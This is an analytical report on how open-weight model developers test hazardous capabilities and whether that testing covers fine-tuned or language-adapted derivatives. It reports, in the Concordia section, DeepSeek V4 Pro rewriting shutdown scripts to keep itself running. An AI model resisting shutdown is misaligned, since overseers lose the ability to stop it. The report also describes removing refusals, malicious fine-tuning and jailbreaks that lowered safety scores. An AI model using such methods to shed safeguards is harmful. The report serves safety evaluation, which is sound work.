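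Meta inferred two of Muse Glimmer's ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0. Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which was rated moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control, so Meta gave Glimmer the same ratings in those areas. It didn't make this inference for chemical and biological risk, perhaps because Muse Spark's rating there was higher.

Reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one is sound if both are measured in the same way, and the coverage test does essentially this. But Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed model. Under version 2, Meta rates cyber capability separately for each kind of deployment, and accounts for fine-tuning only when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model. If Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 only for closed use, the result doesn't show what either model could do after further training. A fine-tuned Glimmer might be better at hacking than an untuned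 Muse Spark.

Meta did test Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk. The table shows four of the six published benchmarks, with scores in percent. Gemma 4 31B is a Google model of similar size, and Kimi K3 is a much more capable open-weight Chinese model.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
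| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| Understanding laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six. Meta concludes that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and is unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran its own tests focused on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and these too led to a rating of moderate or lower.

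The comparison with Kimi K3 is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already get. This is useful to adapters because the argument can also apply to their models. Someone looking for help with a weapon gains little from an Estonian version of Glimmer if they can download Kimi K3, as long as the derivative isn't more capable than Kimi K3 and the person can use Kimi K3 in a language they know. The argument's weakness is that it takes existing models as given. If Kimi K3 is too dangerous, a slightly less capable model is still dangerous, and each new release makes the next one easier to justify.

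Meta doesn't say in its card for Glimmer whether the benchmark scores came from a version without refusals, or whether it gave the model extra training in biology before testing it. For its methods, Meta refers readers to a separate safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark. In its framework, Meta promises such extra training only for Frontier AI, so it had no obligation to do it for Glimmer.

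The card is clearer about who should test the model in new languages. Meta did not evaluate Glimmer in every language it was trained on, and tells developers to do their own safety testing and tuning for their applications and "proposed languages". This is sensible advice for refusals, which developers who adapt the model can test fairly easily, but few of them have the expertise or private test sets to repeat Meta's tests on biological weapons.

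### Muse Spark Open

In October 2026 Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. It appears to be a version of the previously closed Muse Spark 1.2. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judges that Meta gave that model more safety training and that this lowered its score on a general capability index by about one point.

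People who download the model can readily train it further. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Meta encourages developers to customize the model with these tools.

The announcement covers safety briefly. Meta acknowledges that open weights raise particular concerns and says it gave the model "additional safety post-training for that reason". It reports strong safeguards in every category it measured and says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon.

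The announcement doesn't say whether the model met those thresholds because it lacked dangerous capabilities even after fine-tuning, or because it reliably refused. For someone adapting the model, this is the most important thing to know about the assessment, because it would cover a derivative that has lost its refusals only in the first case.

Some evidence supports each possibility. Under version 2, a model at moderate risk or lower needs no particular safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so the extra safety training could be a sign that Meta was relying on refusals. Meta's statement about results also concerns safeguards and doesn't mention capability. Muse Wonder, a stronger model in the same family, could not be cleared of high chemical and biological risk without safeguards.

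But safety training has ordinary purposes too. According to the model card passage that Lambert quotes, the training makes the model more robust against misuse when it runs without the filters a company would normally add. That would be worth doing even for a model with no catastrophic capabilities, because people ask for many other harmful things. Muse Spark Open is also weaker than Muse Wonder, so it may have stayed below the high level without the training. Lambert places it behind two open Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and Meta could have argued, as it did for Glimmer, that the model adds little to what is already available.

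The evidence doesn't settle the question, and an adapter shouldn't assume the more favourable answer. Even if that answer is correct, an adapter planning to train on a large scientific corpus would still need to know how high Meta's fine-tuned version scored.

In version 2, Meta gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that calls for promptly updating the preparedness report. It doesn't require the report to come out before the weights, only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Adapters could begin work on Muse Spark Open on 15 October, when the full evaluation report had not yet been published. Any findings in the report that might have led them to choose another base model would reach them after they had started.

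Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. He expects many people to build on Muse Spark Open despite its licence, which also covers derivatives. As he summarizes the licence, products using the model must display "Built with Muse", companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. None of the terms he lists requires adapters to test a derivative before publishing it.

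## OpenAI's and Thinking Machines' fine-tuning tests before release

Meta promises to train its frontier models in dangerous domains before it publishes their weights. OpenAI had already done this when it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In July, it had delayed the release for more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel.

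*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains why OpenAI's researchers did the extra testing. Developers had mostly assessed open models by counting how often they refused unsafe prompts, which doesn't show what an attacker could turn the models into. The researchers measured that directly through malicious fine-tuning. Their study is the strongest published case that a developer can cover derivatives before they exist.

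### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from a worrying level in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

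They first trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate on them close to 0% without making it worse at general tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in each domain. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string.

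OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. OpenAI ran the tests with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own closed models, which few attackers could match.

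OpenAI had also tried to limit the harmful knowledge an attacker could recover through fine-tuning. It filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets.

### Below o3 and below "High"

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability High if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below the High level. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

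The table shows the four main biology tests. The expert scores come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% by consensus; 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | One point above |
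| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

On the first test, the released version of gpt-oss had scored 0 because it refused to answer.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

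The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. Its small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. The model had never refused these tasks, even before the extra training, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Other methods, including training it on a stronger model's successful solutions, added at most 4 points.

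OpenAI also tested whether the models could break into five simulated computer networks. None of the models, including o3, broke into any of them without hints. These results show that all the models lack something important, but not how close any of them is to acquiring it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either domain, even after this training. In the terms of the coverage test, OpenAI argues that M, the level reached by the fine-tuned model, is below o3's level, which is itself below the threshold T. OpenAI can argue this without publishing T because it only needs a reference model known to be below T.

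The gap between M and T may be small, though. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier, and o3 was near the High threshold. If a derivative of gpt-oss were slightly more capable than OpenAI's fine-tuned version, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether it had crossed the threshold.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

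METR examined an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. It then questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days to better elicit and measure catastrophic capabilities. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

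One outside reviewer made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four existing biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's rating might depend heavily on it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and reran every model. It also added training data closer to what the test measures. After the outside reviews, OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that scientists had never posted online, so models can't have memorized the answers.

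OpenAI also described the attacker it imagined more precisely, separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability, and showed how performance changed with more attempts. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. OpenAI adopted two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests. The model card lists 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

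OpenAI only partly followed one of METR's urgent recommendations, which was to state clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it reaches the rating through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. METR could therefore vouch for much of the work behind M but not for T.

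Outside reviewers found problems in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI fixed several of them before it published the weights. Without that review, M would probably have been less reliable. Petropoulos and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying on its own framework without external oversight, which is fair if oversight means the power to stop a release, since none of the reviewers had that power.

### Inkling without its refusals

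Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters, of which the model uses 41 billion for each token. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the company wants people to customize them.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company's staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and how they responded to harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release, with FAR.AI covering chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Finally, the company fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and ran them through its tests of dangerous capabilities.

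Thinking Machines tested helpful-only variants because, it says, refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for open weights. For example, Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. Thinking Machines found that its own variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to other open-weight models, but it doesn't give the scores.

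This testing covers the first way a derivative can become riskier than its base. If someone adapts Inkling to Estonian and it stops refusing harmful requests, the result should resemble a model that Thinking Machines has already tested. Developers who report only refusal rates give people who adapt their models considerably less information about this risk.

Thinking Machines describes the exercise as a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". This overstates it, because training a model to comply reveals what it already knows and can do, while training it in a domain can also add knowledge, improve its use of specialist tools and make it more persistent at long tasks.

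In the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study, gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so a helpful-only version would have scored about the same as the released one. If OpenAI had tested only that version, it would have learned nothing about what further training could do.

The weaker test can still come close to measuring the worst case. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing, which suggests that the specialist training added relatively little. If Inkling behaved the same way, its helpful-only variants would be a decent approximation of the worst case. But OpenAI could say this about gpt-oss only because it had run the stronger test. The result may not hold for Inkling, and Thinking Machines hasn't reported running the stronger test on it.

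Thinking Machines gives its own reason to doubt that the approximation would hold. It suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents in the pretraining data, and that general reasoning can't easily replace them. An experiment that filtered out such documents supports this. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained without those documents would do badly on a helpful-only test, but an adapter whose corpus happened to contain them could restore the knowledge. This is encouraging for developers who want to make weights safer to publish, but it makes a derivative's capabilities harder to infer from a test that added no data.

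### How far the upper bound reaches

OpenAI's study probably covers most language-adapted derivatives of gpt-oss. To exceed M, someone adapting the model to a language would have to accidentally teach it more about biological weapons or hacking than OpenAI's researchers taught it deliberately with specialist data and training that rewarded correct answers. Most text in a language corpus is about other subjects, and training on it is likely to cause some forgetting.

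The budgets support the same conclusion. The Estonian team used about 10,900 GPU-hours in its main training stages. At a rough price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $33,000, less than a thirtieth of what OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend.

Model size is another reason for confidence. A small team is more likely to adapt gpt-oss-20b than the larger model OpenAI fine-tuned. The 20b version generally does worse on knowledge tests, so the same training would probably leave it less capable of harm than the larger model. This inference from the larger model to the smaller one starts from a model that the developer has already fine-tuned to be harmful, unlike Meta's inference from Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer.

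The weak point of OpenAI's experiment is the kind of training it used. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at using what it knows, while continued pretraining can also add to what it knows. The researchers acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge, and that restoring the documents they had filtered out might have produced further gains, but they didn't try it. A developer adapting the model to another language can spend far less than OpenAI's imagined attacker and still use a kind of training that OpenAI didn't test.

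The tests offer some indirect evidence about language adaptation. OpenAI's o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, but OpenAI hadn't reduced its biology data in the same way. The researchers removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that an attacker may therefore get no quick gains from extra pretraining on biology. If so, pretraining on Estonian web pages should help even less.

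The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. It also concerns only how much biology text a model sees, and halving a large collection may leave most of its facts in place. Adding a few documents that the filter had removed completely could matter more than doubling the number of ordinary papers.

METR also pointed out that OpenAI had not asked it to consider what might happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker increased the model's dangerous capabilities, whether deliberately or not. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights for others to build on. A national language project with a large scientific library would be in a similar position. Rakuten's project shows that organizations adapting models can already work on a large scale.

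OpenAI's researchers also give reasons M might be too low even for the attacker they had in mind. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, whereas other researchers had achieved better results with systems that divide a task among several agents. These limits are ordinary for a study of this kind, but each makes M less reliable as an upper bound.

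These problems grow with time, because M reflects the data, methods and money that OpenAI had in the summer of 2025, while people can go on adapting gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. Later adapters will have better training recipes, cheaper computing and stronger models to write their training data, much as the Estonian team used text from Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss hacking from a stronger model's solutions failed, but the teacher was a precursor of o3. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. gpt-oss may be too weak a base to learn much of this even from a better teacher, but an experiment done in 2025 can't establish that.

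An adapter could reasonably rely on OpenAI's study when the new corpus is mostly general text and the training resembles what was common at the time, which is true of much language adaptation. Relying on it is much harder to justify when the adapter adds a large body of technical literature, or follows language training with reinforcement learning on science or security tasks. The researchers note that training for ordinary scientific or cybersecurity skills could also produce dangerous capability.

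The remaining risk from adaptation, that it gives more people access to the model's capabilities, is probably small for gpt-oss in major languages because the model already works in them. With its longest reasoning, gpt-oss-120b scores 90.0% on the academic exam MMLU and averages 81.3% on the multilingual version. Scores in some languages could be much lower than that average, and adaptation could still improve the model more in a language with as few speakers as Estonian.

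### Marginal risk depends on the date

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group noticeably more dangerous. This marginal risk depends on which other open-weight models people can download when it is released.

The result of OpenAI's comparison depended on when OpenAI made it. At first, it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model that SecureBio could test at the time, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment. Both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Had OpenAI finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

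The comparison was also cautious because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but tested the others without such fine-tuning. It therefore probably underestimated how dangerous the other models could become and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. The result is good evidence about August 2025, but it does not establish an upper limit on what a derivative might be able to do.

Thinking Machines relied almost entirely on marginal risk. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and noted that people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous domains. It recognized that this comparison isn't sufficient on its own, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. But it didn't name a capability level,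 T, at which it would have withheld the weights, and it describes its approach as less than a complete release standard. Without T, its assessment can't meet the second condition of the coverage test, even for a derivative that is no more capable than the variants it tested.

If a team adapts gpt-oss to a new language in 2027, OpenAI's upper bound will be a less reliable guide than it was in 2025, because training methods will have improved. But the derivative's marginal risk will probably be lower, because much stronger open models will be available. The team would have to compare the derivative itself with the models of 2027 rather than rely on the comparison in OpenAI's paper.

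The available models are improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small 31 points on a general capability index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, released about three months earlier. General capability isn't the same as hazardous capability, but when a developer compares a new release with the best available models, a much more capable model can pass than a year ago.

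OpenAI's researchers warn that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level in small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on the invented scale, where the threshold is 60, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer could call the added risk small, but the sixth release would score 63. Derivatives can contribute to this rise because the next developer's baseline includes adapted models. The researchers recommend also considering absolute risk, as OpenAI did when it assessed whether gpt-oss reached High.

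### Later releases by both companies

OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. Thinking Machines mentions them as an example of what open weights make possible. Training a model to classify content should add little hazardous knowledge, so the original study probably covers these derivatives, though it is unclear whether OpenAI repeated any of the tests. OpenAI's newest language models, announced in September and October 2026, appear to be closed, which would keep any derivatives under the company's control.

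Thinking Machines has continued to publish weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, the company offered the model first through Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, and planned to release the weights a week later, once outside organisations had finished safety testing. Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop, followed on 20 November with its weights available immediately. The safety discussion in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) is mainly about whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning given its unusual design. Neither announcement shows that the company repeated its helpful-only test, and Mini is the model that small teams could most easily adapt.

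A company could address part of the problem that OpenAI's study leaves open by offering a model through a fine-tuning service before releasing its weights. While the weights stay on the company's servers, other teams can train the model on their own data, and the company can monitor what they do and withdraw access. It could also test some of the resulting derivatives for hazardous capability before deciding whether to publish the weights, instead of guessing what future derivatives might do. A week is too short for this, because few teams could assemble a corpus, adapt a 594-billion-parameter model and have someone test it in that time. The company will not be able to monitor teams that start after the weights are public.

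## What has been published about Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma as bases

OpenAI's and Thinking Machines' tests help only developers who adapt gpt-oss or Inkling. The Thai project started from Alibaba's Qwen, the Slovene one from Google's Gemma, and Rakuten apparently from DeepSeek-V3. Qwen is now the world's most downloaded open-weight family, according to *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Small teams are less likely to build on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, because its current models have close to 3 trillion parameters, but other developers compare their own releases with it.

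The table lists the newest open release in each family and the tests for hazardous capabilities its developer is known to have run or commissioned.

| Family | Newest open release | Reported testing | Refusals removed? | Fine-tuned first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | None in launch coverage | – | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, October 2026 | Outside test of a related model, V4 Pro 0813, November 2026 | No, though some tests ran without filters | No |
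| Kimi (Moonshot) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026, with weights promised by 4 November | Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4, April 2026 | General safety statement | Not reported | Not reported |

A developer may have run tests that it kept private, but people adapting its model can't use those results. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but the evaluation's scope and timing remained unknown.

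### DeepSeek tests without filters but with refusals

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which set out for the first time under what conditions it would keep a model's weights private. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day. It is unclear why it disappeared or whether the policy still stands.

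DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model cleared for one isn't automatically cleared for the other. DeepSeek assigns a level in each risk area, and the levels below come from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

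| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

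The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The red lines describe unacceptable risks by who poses the threat, where the model is running and what it enables.

An L1 rating is a judgment about marginal risk, so a developer adapting the model would learn from it that a stronger open model exists, but not how close the base is to being dangerous. DeepSeek also plans to record each release's cumulative contribution to risk, which partly addresses the concern that many small increases in risk add up. At L3, the safety margin would be the most useful number for the developer because it limits how much capability further training could safely add, but DeepSeek keeps it in its internal records.

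DeepSeek says it will turn off its hosted service's filters when testing any model whose weights it plans to release, because the filters don't come with the weights. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, describes the aim as getting close to what outsiders receive. Outsiders can also modify the model once they have it. Turning off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and press accounts of the policy mention no step to remove them.

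### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation shortly before it posted the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings.

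The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

Its safeguards were weaker. When testers adapted their jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved robustness by 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk area. The model also rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, although it often seemed to recognise this kind of test.

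Concordia tested the model by sending prompts through an API and reading the answers, so it could not train the refusals away or teach the model more biology. It checked its capability-test logs for refusals, which made it less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. The capability results may therefore be close to those of a helpful-only variant, but they don't provide M, so they fall short of the standard in Concordia's own framework for open weights.

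The results are also for V4 Pro. Anyone who relies on them when adapting the newer V4.1 Flash would have to assume that Flash is no more dangerous than V4 Pro. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists Flash at 552 billion parameters under the permissive MIT licence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an earlier version of V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today describes nine benchmarks in five areas, with results similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. These results are mostly useful as a warning, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in the summer of 2025, so having GPT-5's general ability doesn't show that a model is safely below that level.

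Rakuten's apparent base, DeepSeek's V3, is older. V3 and R1 scored slightly above average against leading American models in DeepSeek's 2025 safety tests, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*, but DeepSeek judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. Jailbreaks increased harmful answers from every model, and open models were the most vulnerable. A developer adapting V3 could take this as a reason to add filters, but the tests measured how readily the models gave harmful answers, not what hazardous knowledge V3 has.

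### Kimi K3 attempted the hacking tasks without being retrained

The clearest government result concerns Kimi K3. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the model's hacking ability in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June, which scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

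The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access.

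The team switched off system-level safeguards for the US models. It doesn't report doing so for Kimi K3, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Refusals therefore probably didn't lower its results much, and the test is a reasonable substitute for a helpful-only one. The test still covers only hacking, and the team reports no attempt to improve K3 through fine-tuning. The way Moonshot hosted the model also restricted which tests the team could run.

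Moonshot released the K3 weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) finds Moonshot unusually frank about how it measured and lowered the model's ability to write working exploits.

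This is more than many developers do, since Moonshot tried to change what the model can do before releasing it. It is unclear how long the change would survive further training. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mostly in its later training. If Moonshot also made the reduction at that stage, much of the underlying knowledge may still be in the weights, and someone adapting the model could accidentally restore some of it by training on code. Anyone who wants the unreduced version can also use K3.

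*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, covered more than hacking, including dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications), jailbreaks, honesty and other behaviour. It compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, with the official weights run unfiltered on another company's servers. The model reasoned before answering only in the first setup, so the filter can't be assumed to explain every difference between them. Turning reasoning off may also have lowered the unfiltered model's capability scores. Neither setup removed the refusals trained into the weights.

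### Small Qwen and Gemma models

Governments and auditors mostly test the largest models, while most developers who adapt models to other languages can afford only small ones. Alibaba's newest open model is a good example of a practical base. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, released under an Apache 2.0 licence. The article covers the model's design, training and software support, but mentions no tests of whether it could help with weapons or hacking.

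Сизов reports that Alibaba strengthened the safeguards in its flagship, Qwen4-Max, after incidents that raised concerns about the cyber risks of open-weight models. But Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept that model's weights private and promised smaller open versions instead. It is unclear whether the smaller models received the same safeguards.

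Google DeepMind's launch page, *Gemma 4*, has a short safety statement that describes the models' treatment as rigorous. The statement is too general for someone adapting the models to compare a derivative against. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which frontier models could cause severe harm without safeguards. However, the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google may not consider it a frontier model, much as Meta excluded Muse Glimmer from that category.

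Some of the most useful figures on Gemma's hazardous knowledge come from Meta, which used Gemma 4 31B as a comparison for Glimmer. Meta doesn't say whether it removed Gemma's refusals. Refusals could account for at most the 14 points Gemma missed on WMDP's biology questions, so they can't have mattered much there, but they could have lowered its virology score considerably.

Google publishes Gemma 4 in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. A team adapting Gemma 4 to another language could therefore start from the pretrained version, without Google's refusal training. The Estonian team likewise started from a Meta model without Meta's refusal training.

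A model's small size is also less reassuring than it used to be. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.7%, compared with 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b, according to The Decoder. Even Qwen3.5 9B, which a university team could adapt, scores 80.6%. GPQA doesn't measure hazardous capability, but these results make it risky to assume that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss also covers smaller models from other companies. In 2025, Qwen3 Thinking was already competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss from that study, without similar fine-tuning.

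### Why developers publish so little

Part of the explanation is legal. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A Chinese developer could therefore work hard to comply without producing the kind of result that someone adapting its model needs.

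Experts cited by Digitimes say that the authorities' concern about AI risks also makes Chinese companies cautious about what they publish, because the companies don't want to undermine market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, says that American companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to help raise money.

DeepSeek says it stays open because open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves and allow users to keep data under their own control. It also expects the organisations that deploy its models to do some of the safety work, and promises them model cards with the information they need. According to 程, DeepSeek will use each card to confirm that it assessed the model under its policy, list the risk areas covered and summarise the results, including any outside tests. If DeepSeek keeps that promise, its future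 models will be much easier to judge as bases.

Leaving safeguards to deployers is sensible for everyday misuse of a hosted chatbot but, as with Rakuten's guardrails, it does nothing about downloaded copies.

### What an adapter can rely on

There is no known assessment of Qwen4-35B-A3B that an adapted version could rely on, even if the new training data is harmless. The adapted model may well be safe, but that would have to be shown some other way. Gemma 4 has a few scores on hazardous knowledge but no worst-case test.

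An outside evaluation can supply a missing baseline if it tested the same weights and refusals didn't lower the scores. The Kimi K3 hacking results nearly meet both conditions, so they would be a useful baseline for a K3 derivative's hacking ability, but not for its knowledge of biology. Concordia's capability results are a weaker baseline for derivatives of V4 Pro because the tested model still refused requests. Neither evaluation shows what the model could do after further training.

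Adapters can do some of this measurement themselves because they have the weights. They could remove the refusals from private copies of the base and the derivative, then give both the same public questions, such as WMDP's. If the derivative scored no higher, the adaptation probably added little of the knowledge those questions cover. This comparison would take much less compute than continued pretraining, but it would not show how dangerous the base already was.

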